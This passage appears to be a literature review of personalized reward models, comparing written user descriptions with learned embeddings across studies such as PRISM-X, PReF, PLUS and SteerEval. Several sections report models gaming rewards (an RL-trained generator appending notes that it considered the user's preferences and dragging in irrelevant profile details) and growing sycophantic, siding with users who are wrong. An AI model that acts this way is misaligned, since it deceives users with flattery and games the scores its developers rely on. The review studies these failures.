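The estimates may also exaggerate how much people differ, because Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as independent and didn't track individuals across votes. If the same person likes links when researching a purchase but dislikes them when asking for a poem, this appears in the model as a difference between users. The profile "likes links" would be wrong whenever that person asked for a poem. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

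They also tested whether a language model can use such statements. They simulated users from the estimated tastes and told Gemini 2.5 Pro what each user liked. Using the same estimated tastes, they predicted that these users would prefer the resulting answers to Gemini's ordinary ones in 68% of comparisons. No person judged the answers. The test therefore shows that Gemini can follow an accurate statement about style, but it doesn't show that real users would write one.

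In a related simulation, the researchers tried to learn users' tastes from their choices instead. After 40 comparisons, a system that picked among several models' answers achieved 58% of the benefit of knowing the user's tastes exactly. If people can accurately report whether they like links and tables, a few direct questions could replace many comparisons.

### Choices also change

Treating choices as the correct answer assumes that people would choose the same way again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. More than 400 people completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session.

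Participants changed their answers to the repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question. These changes limit how accurate any model can be. People were least consistent on questions with many trade-offs. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

Some of these changes may be worth studying rather than correcting. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers would need to ask people for their reasons. What people say can therefore help researchers interpret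 their choices even when it doesn't predict them.

Other choices may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the idea of non-attitudes, answers that people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant when they have no real opinion. According to the paper, many judgments are genuine, particularly when one response is clearly better. But people mostly agree on those pairs. The pairs that matter for personalization are often closer, and a participant who has to choose may pick a response without preferring it.

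### Which should govern

When a user's stated preference conflicts with their choices, there is a good case for following the statement. A student might write "give me hints, not solutions" and then, late at night, pick the full solution every time. A reward model trained to predict those choices would learn to favor solutions, even though the student had anticipated this impulse and asked for help resisting it.

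People can also choose a response because it flatters them. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made chatbots more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, traits that participants rewarded in short sessions. Few people would write in a profile that they want a chatbot to agree with them when they're wrong. People can also choose by mistake, for example when they assume a longer answer is more factual and it isn't.

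A statement lets people say which of their inclinations they endorse. They can also read and correct it, which they can't easily do with a pattern in their past ratings. Participants in PRISM-X preferred methods that asked for their preferences or judgments over methods that inferred them from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles.

Stated preferences also have weaknesses. People may describe how they would like to appear, for instance by asking for opposing views they never want to read. They may also ask for something without knowing what it involves. Someone who requests brief answers may discover only when picking a longer one that brief answers leave out exceptions to a rule. Following the original request would then hold them to a preference they had good reason to abandon. Ellis and Huang note that when statements and choices conflict in this way, a person's true preference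 may be unclear.

Many apparent conflicts between stated preferences and choices may also not be real. A user who asks for factual answers and picks long ones is being consistent, even if a measure based on word count treats the choice as a conflict. SynthesizeMe's personas matched their own users' written preferences only slightly more often than randomly paired personas did, but this could be because the personas were vague rather than because people chose against their preferences.

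The case for following a user's stated preference over their past choices is strongest when the preference is specific, like "no emoji" or "hints only", because ignoring it takes away the user's control over something they clearly asked for. The case is weaker for a broad value such as honesty, where past choices can show what the user means by the word. If a user repeatedly chooses against a specific request, the system could point this out and ask whether the request still stands.

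Developers influence, even unintentionally, whether a model favors what people say they want or what they choose. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's instructions and their past choices, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training explain the gap. A reward model would similarly favor stated preferences if its labels were written to fit a description, and actual choices if the labels came from real votes.

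Pairwise accuracy can't settle the argument because it treats every choice as correct. In the hints example, a reward model that follows the student's request would be marked wrong each time the student gives in. Faithfulness to the description needs a separate test, such as changing the description and checking whether the ranking changes with it. To find out which answer the student would stand by, researchers need to show them the conflict between their request and their choice and ask, preferably the next day.

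## Text descriptions compared with learned user embeddings

User embeddings can't be read as text, and they need choices from every new user. But they don't rely on people to say what they like, and they can take very little compute to use.

### How the alternatives represent a user

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) encodes a user's past comparisons as a vector, which has 512 numbers in the version Nam and colleagues tested. PAL (Pluralistic Alignment Framework) learns a limited set of typical preference profiles and, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, gives each user a weight for each profile.

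Other methods put the weights on features of the response. In Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, the reward is

r(x, y | user) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

A network learns the features φ from many people's comparisons, and each person has their own weights w. If some users like detail and others like brevity, one feature that measures detail is enough, with a positive weight for the first group and a negative weight for the second. To add a user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights, using logistic regression. PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), has the same form.

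The features have to be learned from data that record who made each choice. When Barreto and colleagues took a pooled model's features and refitted the weights for each user, the predictions were no better than the pooled model's. Pooled training does little to preserve a feature that half of people like and half dislike.

The number of choices a new user has to make depends on the method. Barreto and colleagues' model adapted well with 30 choices. PReF needs fewer because it picks each comparison to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Fifteen comparisons picked this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. With a text description, one typed sentence can be enough to start.

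Text can also express exceptions easily, such as "keep it short, except about my medication". A weighted sum can represent this only if one of its features already treats length differently in medical questions, which is unlikely unless the people in the training data disagreed about it. However, weights can record how strongly someone prefers something, and they can capture tastes the person has never put into words. They are also partly interpretable. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name each PReF feature based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

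Scoring the same response for many users takes much less compute with per-user weights than with text descriptions. The response's features don't depend on the user, so once the model has computed them, it can score the response for another user with a few multiplications. A reward model conditioned on descriptions has to process the response again for each user.

### Many raters or many choices per rater

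Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound that applies to any reward model that takes the user into account. Suppose m randomly chosen raters each make n comparisons. Let W be how much the loss varies within one rater's comparisons, on average, and B how much the average loss varies between raters, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

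|true loss − training loss| ≤ [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ).

More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term, so the bound never reaches zero with a fixed number of raters. Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. The bound is 0.043 if 100 raters make 100 comparisons each, and 0.006 if 10,000 raters make one each.

By this measure, it is best to collect one comparison from each of many people. But one comparison provides almost no information about a person's weights, so methods that fit weights can follow this advice only to a limited extent. A text-conditioned reward model can learn from one comparison per person if each rater also writes a description, because the descriptions link people who share a preference. PReF instead needs many people to judge the same pairs of responses. PRISM has no such overlap, so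 Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to play the participants and add judgments, giving 50 per prompt.

### PLUS against VPL

Nam and colleagues compared VPL with PLUS, which trains a summarizer and a reward model together. The results below are for reward models with 0.5B parameters. "Past choices" refers to a reward model that reads the user's earlier comparisons directly.

| Test | Pooled | VPL | Past choices | Untrained summaries | PLUS |
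|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 44.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Pets, new animals | 49.5% | 44.8% | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P-2 | 58.1% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P-4 | 52.7% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 61.8% |
| PRISM | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.1% | – | 62.9% |

In the "new animals" test, the models were trained on users who like cats or dogs, then tested on predicting the choices of users who like rabbits or birds. VPL's encoder had learned to tell cat lovers from dog lovers, and its vectors did not help predict the new users' choices. A summary that mentions rabbits still works because the reward model is built on a language model that has already learned the word. Even summaries from an untrained summarizer reached 85.8% accuracy, so most of PLUS's lead here comes from using text instead of vectors. The test suits text very well, since the reward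 model only has to match the animal in the summary to the animal in the response.

On P-2, untrained summaries did about as well as VPL, and PLUS's lead came from training the summarizer. Nam and colleagues suggest that VPL performed poorly because it compresses the user's history into a fixed-length vector. That can't be the whole explanation, because a P-2 user prefers either helpfulness or honesty, and a single number is enough to represent that preference. The encoder more likely failed to infer the user's type from the examples.

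On PRISM, which has data from real people, the lead is only 2.5 points over VPL and 3.1 over the pooled model. The lead over the pooled model disappears for participants who were not in the training data.

### Simulated users who favor weights

*Using Context Is Not Enough*, from September 2026, reports much worse results for PLUS and VPL. In its rerun on P-2 with a 0.5B model, PLUS scored 51.8% and VPL 50.2%, compared with 49.9% for a pooled model. The paper's own method, P-TTT, scored 75.4%.

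P-TTT changes some of the reward model's weights for each user, without the usual cost of fine-tuning. It takes an internal vector k that summarizes each response, and for every past comparison it updates a weight matrix M by

M ← M + ηv(k chosen − k rejected)ᵀ,

where v is a learned direction linked to higher reward and η sets the size of the step. In the simplified one-layer case that the paper analyzes, this changes a new response's score in proportion to

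Σ (k chosen − k rejected) · k new.

P-TTT raises a response's score for resembling what the user chose and lowers it for resembling what they rejected. The sum over past comparisons is a single vector, so P-TTT in effect computes a user embedding by addition.

Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the history exactly reverses the sign of this change. The model's choice also reverses only if the change outweighs its default preference. In the paper's tests, 78% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions reversed, compared with 14% for reward models given the past comparisons as text. P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as those models because it doesn't reprocess the history for every response.

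It's hard to reconcile PLUS's 51.8% here with the 69.4% that Nam and colleagues report. The pooled models' scores differ by eight points between the two evaluations, so the two versions of P-2 probably aren't the same. The rerun also used 0.5B or 1B models for all methods, so PLUS's summarizer may have been smaller than the original 3B one. Neither difference clearly explains such a large drop. The rerun's three datasets all use simulated users, so P-TTT's lead may not carry over to real people, who are less consistent.

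Barreto and colleagues' main experiments also use simulated users, each of whom likes or dislikes 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of choices, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with the same comparisons in their prompts. A language model would be unlikely to guess from ten examples that someone likes adverbs. It might do much better if the user told it, but the experiment included no written descriptions. The simulated users also followed a weighted sum exactly, which is the form that Barreto and colleagues' model assumes.

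Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM participants' written wishes for an AI model as system prompts, and the resulting answers beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time when its weights were fitted to five of a user's choices, and 80.2% with ten.

However, language models made the choices PReF learned from and also judged the answers, so PReF could fit its weights to a judge much like the one that scored it. PReF also used the reward to guide generation, whereas a system prompt only gives instructions. A pooled reward model, which has no information about the user, trailed PReF by about ten points on PRISM when used the same way, so it would apparently have beaten the written prompts too.

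In a small study, 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons each and then judged answers personalized from their choices. They preferred these to GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The study didn't include answers optimized for a pooled reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from personalization. The researchers compared PReF with VPL and PAL only in simulation. With 20 choices per user, PReF's answers won 85% of comparisons with unpersonalized ones, VPL's 80% and PAL's 61%. With five choices, VPL did as well as PReF.

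### Pooled models on real choices

Ryan and colleagues tested text and embedding methods on PersonalRewardBench, a filtered set of choices made by Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. The SynthesizeMe row shows the best result among prompts that gave a judge a persona, the user's past choices, or both.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, untrained judge | 54.8% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
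| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| The same, with personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The pooled reward model beat every personalized method that didn't build on it. Adding personas to it changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.7 points across three model sizes, well within the margins of error.

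The comparison is uneven because the pooled model had more training data. It doesn't need a user's history, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 comparisons from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. A method that learns how users differ needs people with several past choices, but the benchmark's training group for Arena has only 23 users. Similarly, only 18% of the Arena training examples and 59% of the PRISM examples for the reward model with personas came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, because the other users had made too few choices.

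Text and embeddings are also hard to compare using this table. VPL beat SynthesizeMe by three to six points on PRISM, but VPL was trained on people's choices and the SynthesizeMe judge wasn't. On Arena with the 8B model, SynthesizeMe scored higher, although the margin of error for VPL was almost six points. A fair test would train both methods on the same users and change only how the model represents those users.

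*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, also from September 2026, shows in its 64-candidate test how the effect of training can be mistaken for personalization. On the Amazon data, where the candidates explain why a product suits a particular user, VPL's picks overlapped with the user's own text by 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1. PAL and PReF both scored 0.260, while SynthesizeMe's untrained judge scored 0.196.

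Giving each user somebody else's fitted weights or past choices changed the score of every trained method by at most 0.0008. The embeddings therefore contributed almost nothing to the lead over SynthesizeMe, which came from learning what kinds of candidates score well on this measure. According to the paper, the user information made no difference because the language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the candidates. If the candidates are all equally personalized, a reward model can add little personalization by choosing among them.

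### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

The best evidence from real people tests models that write responses, not reward models. The 530 people who returned for PRISM-X in September 2025 came from 52 countries. Kirk and colleagues had each of them talk to four anonymous chatbots side by side:

- **Base.** Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it.
- **Pooled.** The same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
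- **Personalized.** The same model, trained on the same ratings along with an embedding for each participant. The embedding takes up the space of ten tokens in front of the prompt.
- **Prompted.** A Llama model with a text about the participant in its prompt and no training on PRISM.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the prompted chatbot. Each version used either an 8B or a 70B model, and its prompt contained either the participant's demographics alone or the demographics and a summary written by GPT-4o. The summary drew on the participant's written preferences and their rated conversations from 2023.

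Participants did this four times, once on any topic, once on their values, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message and picked the best of the four replies. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them out of 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

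| Chatbot | Picked after the opening message | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned chatbots clearly beat the others, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject the original PRISM study hadn't assigned. Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings. Personal embeddings added a small but statistically significant 1.5 points to the rating, but the two chatbots' shares of first-place rankings didn't differ significantly.

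Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have been somewhat personal. People who ask about the same things tend to share tastes, so a model can learn what suits them from the question alone. This would help explain why participants also judged the pooled chatbot more personalized than the prompted one, even though only the prompted one had information about them. In 79% of cases, the reply people liked best was also the one they found most personalized.

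### Why the text prompts lost

The prompted chatbot's replies averaged 262 characters on the first turn, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two fine-tuned models. The odds that a participant would pick a reply were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters, so the 44-character gap with the base model would multiply the prompted chatbot's odds by 1.57^(−0.44), or 0.82. Its actual odds were 0.80 times the base model's, so length could account for nearly all of its disadvantage. When the researchers controlled for length, the disadvantage was no longer significant in participants' picks and rankings.

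The same calculation gives the fine-tuned chatbots 1.25 times the base model's odds. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled chatbot and 1.46 for the personalized one. Length therefore explains much of their advantage too, but the personalized chatbot stayed significantly ahead of the base model after the researchers controlled for length.

The content of the text also seems to have mattered. Chatbots prompted with demographics alone were rated 52 on average, while those that also had the summary averaged 59. The personalized chatbot averaged 65, 5.8 points above the base model, so the base model averaged about 59 too. The summaries apparently neither helped nor hurt, and the demographic prompts caused most of the loss. The descriptions weren't badly out of date, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

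Kirk and colleagues propose that the embeddings captured preferences that people can't express in words. The experiment can't establish this, because no chatbot in it had been trained to use descriptions. The personalized model learned to use its embeddings from tens of thousands of ratings, whereas the prompted models received a text and relied on their general abilities. The experiment lacked a chatbot trained on the same ratings with each participant's description in place of the embedding. The researchers also caution that they used small models and didn't optimize the prompts.

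### Sycophancy and simulated users

The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits to measure how much fine-tuning had changed the chatbots' behavior. Fine-tuned chatbots scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on seeking a relationship with the user and 0.46 higher on specificity.

With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the changes in behavior gives about 2.2 rating points from specificity and 1.8 from the other two together. So a good part of the improvement was useful, but almost half of what these traits explain came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. A reward model trained on the same ratings would probably learn to reward those two traits as well as specificity, whether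 it represents users with text or with vectors.

In a repeat of the experiment, GPT-4o played each participant, based on the person's demographics, written preferences and statement of values. This in effect tests an LLM judge that reads a user description. Overall, GPT-4o's rankings agreed closely with people's, with a correlation of 0.99 when it read the participants' real conversations, but it ranked the pooled chatbot slightly ahead of the personalized one.

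GPT-4o did much worse for individuals. After reading the same conversations, it identified the participant's favorite chatbot 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time, about what it would have scored by always naming the most popular chatbot.

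Some of these errors had nothing to do with the user. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time, even though the order was random. GPT-4o was also unrealistic as a user, because it was more flattering and polished than the participants, repeated details from its profile, and preferred general policy debates to subjects such as abortion or immigration. A flattering message from a real user tended to make the chatbot's next reply more flattering, while one from a simulated user tended to make it less flattering.

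Most comparisons between text and embeddings rely on simulated users. A simulation can rank methods correctly on average and still be wrong about individuals, which matters because the case for personalization depends on individuals. In PRISM-X, the simulation was least reliable when comparing the personalized and pooled chatbots, the only comparison whose result it could reverse.

### Turning descriptions into embeddings

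Some systems write a description first and then convert it into a vector, so people can read the description and scoring takes little compute. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai et al., 2026) does this for product recommendations with a method called BLUE. A 1B language model writes a profile from the user's past ratings, and a frozen embedding model turns the profile into a vector. The system then ranks products by how similar their vectors are to the profile's vector.

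They train the profile writer with reinforcement learning. Part of its reward is

log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity between e and the user's actual next item, the sⱼ are the similarities to other items, and τ controls how much small differences count. If there is only one other item, this simplifies to log σ((s⁺ − s)/τ). That is the reward PLUS gives its summarizer, with similarity in place of the reward model's score.

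For example, if τ is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.8 for the item the user bought and 0.6 for the alternative, the reward is log 0.88, or about −0.13. The writer also receives a point if it picks the next item from a list using only the profile, which encourages it to write informative text.

Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing purchases and tested it on books, electronics, sports equipment and Google reviews of local businesses. It ranked users' next items in these new categories better than the competing methods did. A language model also predicted users' purchases and ratings better from the profiles than from the users' raw histories. As in the Pets test with new animals, text descriptions seem to transfer well to new subjects. But the study didn't test choices between chatbot responses, where the same person's preference can depend on the question.

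The small ranker from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* is also a hybrid. Its user vector is the language model's internal state after it processes the user's profile. A network of 2.8 million parameters combines this vector with similar ones for the question and the candidate response, and returns a score. Scoring is about 10,000 times faster than with an 8B reward model, and a new user doesn't have to compare any responses.

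On the Amazon data, the ranker scored 0.264, about the same as VPL, which had labeled comparisons from each user. But in the swap test, replacing a user's profile vector with someone else's hardly changed the ranker's score. To find out whether such a ranker can use a profile at all, researchers would have to repeat the test with candidates that a language model wrote without seeing the user's profile.

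## Editing the description and optimizing responses for it

A common argument for representing preferences as text rather than embeddings is that users can read a description and correct it. This gives them control only if they understand the text, the scores depend on it, and an edit shifts the scores in the direction they intended. That dependence is also a risk when a developer optimizes answers for the score, because an answer may score well by repeating the description or agreeing with it.

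### Correcting a profile

Meta has tested editable profiles at scale in video recommendation. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers a list of interests from each user's activity and lets the user add or remove entries. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, at 41%, was that the user had watched videos on the subject without caring about it. Users know whether they care about a subject, which is hard to infer from viewing data.

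Meta stores users' corrections separately, so later inference can't overwrite them. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added, though some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomized test, removing everything that acts on the edits lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, and 11.1 of those came from removing slots near the top of the feed that Meta reserves for new interests. An ordinary reward model has no reserved slots, so an edit works only if the model has learned to score responses differently when the description changes.

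Users also see only some of the inferred interests and none of the recommender's other learned state. They could correct every visible line and still get recommendations based on what they can't see.

### When an edit raises every score

A text profile can affect a model's predictions without personalizing them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeats a 2024 study by Ramos and colleagues in which a language model summarizes a user's reviews as a profile. A second model then predicts the user's rating of a product, from 1 to 5, from the profile and the product's title. Mamie and van den Bergh matched the original accuracy fairly closely, then tested what happens when someone edits a profile.

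The researchers changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and scored 330 films and shows, split evenly among romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime and 0.059 for romance, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance. Crime titles moved up by about four places out of 330, so the user would have received almost the same list with slightly higher predicted ratings.

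The reason is visible when the predicted rating is split into parts:

rating = average + item effect + profile effect + interaction.

The profile effect is the same for every item, so only the interaction between profile and item can make two users' rankings differ. The profile effect accounted for about 48% of the variation in predictions, which suggests the model had mostly learned which profiles belong to generous raters. The interaction accounted for 4% when the model saw only titles and 16% when it also saw descriptions.

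Mamie and van den Bergh then checked whether the model personalized at all. For each of 200 users, several systems ranked one item the user had chosen among 99 that the user had never interacted with:

| System | Average percentile of the user's item |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization trained to rank items | 81 |
| Popularity, the same for everyone | 70 |
| Matrix factorization trained to predict ratings | 55 |
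| Profile model, titles only | 54 |
| Profile model, titles and descriptions | 51 |

Chance is 50, so the profile model barely personalized, and it did much worse than recommending popular items. Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. Every training example is an item the user chose and reviewed, so the data contains no mismatches between users and items. The model can predict ratings well from how generous the user is and how good the item is alone.

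The two matrix factorization results support this explanation, since the version trained on ratings did almost as badly as the profile model. But the researchers didn't test it directly by retraining the profile model to rank items. The model also appears to have been GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, and a larger one might have connected "detective investigations" with crime films.

Reward models avoid part of this problem, since the usual pairwise loss does not decrease when the model learns that a user rates generously, and every pair includes a response the user rejected. They can still rank responses by general quality without using the profile.

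### Changing one sentence

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measures how single-sentence edits to a profile affect film recommendations. Each edit adds a request for more or less of a kind of film, such as mysteries or films in which a dog dies. The paper then measures the chance that a random film of that kind ranks above a random film of any other kind.

When Llama 3.1 8B scored the films, asking for more of a feature raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. Both effects are statistically clear but small. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies lowered the chance by only 0.1 points. When the researchers stated in each film's description whether it had the feature, the average effects grew to 13.0 and 16.8 points. Evidently the model could interpret the requests but lacked information about which films they applied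 to. A reward model processes the whole response, so it can check for bullet points without outside knowledge, but it may lack the information needed to tell whether a recipe contains something the user can't eat.

With a ranker based on embeddings, asking for less of something raised the chance by 4.7 points instead of lowering it, while asking for more raised it by 6.4. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, brings the profile's vector closer to films about it. Hybrid systems that turn a written profile into a vector, such as BLUE, could have the same problem with dislikes.

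The corresponding test for a reward model would keep the question and both responses fixed, change one line of the description z to get z′, and compute

D = [r(x, y₁ | z′) − r(x, y₂ | z′)] − [r(x, y₁ | z) − r(x, y₂ | z)].

Suppose the new line is "no bullet points". If y₁ is prose and y₂ is a list, D should be positive. If both are prose, D should be close to zero. The record swaps in *Less Is Personal* are similar, but Liu and colleagues measure the change in the likelihood of a reference answer instead of the change in reward.

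Editing a profile can have a large effect on models that write responses. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed a preference listed in the profile, and 94.8% of answers switched to the opposite side. They treat this as evidence of sycophancy because their questions called for a neutral answer. For a question of taste, the same switch would be the control that editable profiles are supposed to provide.

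### Choosing the answer with the best score

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, favors answers the reward model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of how much the user would like the answer and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 above average, but half of that lead will come from the error.

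Reward model errors that depend on the profile can make the selected answer look personal. Suppose one answer in ten includes a useless phrase such as "as a nurse, you'll appreciate this", and the phrase adds enough to the score to put the answer first. The best of 16 sampled answers then includes the phrase 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of the time. The small gain from best-of-64 selection with the Janus reward model doesn't show whether anything like this happened.

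Reinforcement learning can go further and train the generator to include the phrase in nearly every answer. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) report this in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7B model against a scalar reward model that read user profiles, and the generator learned to end its answers with a note that they took the user's background and preferences into account. In another of their examples, an answer about restaurants near a robotics exhibition brought up the user's Tesla and compared a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors.

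They also trained the generator against a reward model that writes a critique before scoring:

| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 995 tokens | 51.8% |
| Writes a critique first | 409 tokens | 59.5% |
| Writes a critique, and the generator revises its answer | 447 tokens | 64.1% |

This difference was hard to predict from pairwise accuracy. The 14B versions of the two reward models scored 78.7% and 80.6% on the same benchmark, and the 7B versions were practically tied. Most answers in such a benchmark were not optimized against the model being tested, so few exploit its weaknesses.

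The improvement may come from the training scores rather than the critique. Zhu and colleagues trained the critique-writing model on GPT-4o-mini's scores for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness, and they instructed GPT-4o-mini to penalize forced mentions of the user's details. A scalar model trained on the same scores might also have been less prone to the problem.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) trains reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred response with access to the user's profile and the rejected one without it. As with PERSONA's rewrites, a reward model could get many of these pairs right by rewarding any mention of the user's traits.

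### Rewarding the profile and the answer together

RLPA (reinforcement learning for personalized alignment) trains one model to infer a user's profile and use it in the same conversation. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025), a 3B model talks to GPT-4o-mini, which plays a user and gradually reveals a hidden profile. At each turn, the model writes an answer and its current estimate of the profile, and receives a reward for each.

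If P is the set of true attributes and P̂ the set the model has inferred, the profile reward is

2 × |P̂ ∩ P| / (|P̂| + |P|).

For example, if a user has ten attributes and the model lists six, four of them correct, the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. The other reward is 1 if GPT-4o-mini judges the answer natural, relevant, logically consistent, engaging and informative given the inferred profile, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the sum of the two.

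Without the profile reward, the model could infer the wrong profile, follow it and still receive the full answer reward. On new simulated users, training with both rewards gave an average alignment score of 73.4 out of 100, compared with 66.2 for the answer reward alone and 45.5 for the profile reward alone. GPT-4o scored 74.6 when prompted to critique its own answers. When the user's preferences changed at the sixth turn, the RLPA model scored 70.3 on that turn and 82.4 three turns later, while a DPO-trained model's score fell from 71.6 to 25.7.

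Adding a guess to the profile raises the expected profile reward whenever the guess's chance of being right exceeds half the current reward. If the current reward is 0.5, a guess with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected reward, even if it concerns the user's health or politics. The answer reward has no explicit criterion for factual accuracy, so an engaging answer that confirms a false belief could earn full reward. All the users were simulated, and GPT-4o-mini both played them in training and graded the answers, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

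### Agreement with the person in the profile

PRISM-X found that training on people's ratings made chatbots more sycophantic even without written profiles. Other studies show that adding a profile can increase sycophancy without further training.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

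| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a profile based on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. The summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

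Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they had written, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular synthetic persona. Putting the persona's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another persona's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between the profile and the message.

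Wang and colleagues report much larger effects. On their scale, where 100 means no drift toward the user's preferences, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76 to 10 when it received a profile. This scale doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement as carefully, which probably explains some of the difference. Asking models to first consider whether the profile was relevant removed most needless references to it but much less of the sycophancy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had both a profile and retrieved memories, its score for avoiding needless references rose from 22 to 81, while its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 0.4 to 21.

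These studies tested models that write answers. Whether a reward model adds to the problem depends on whose choices it was trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. On Chatbot Arena, the difference was 8.6 points overall and 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the figures were 1.5 and −2.3. A reward model trained on Arena votes could therefore learn to favor answers that side with a user who is in the wrong.

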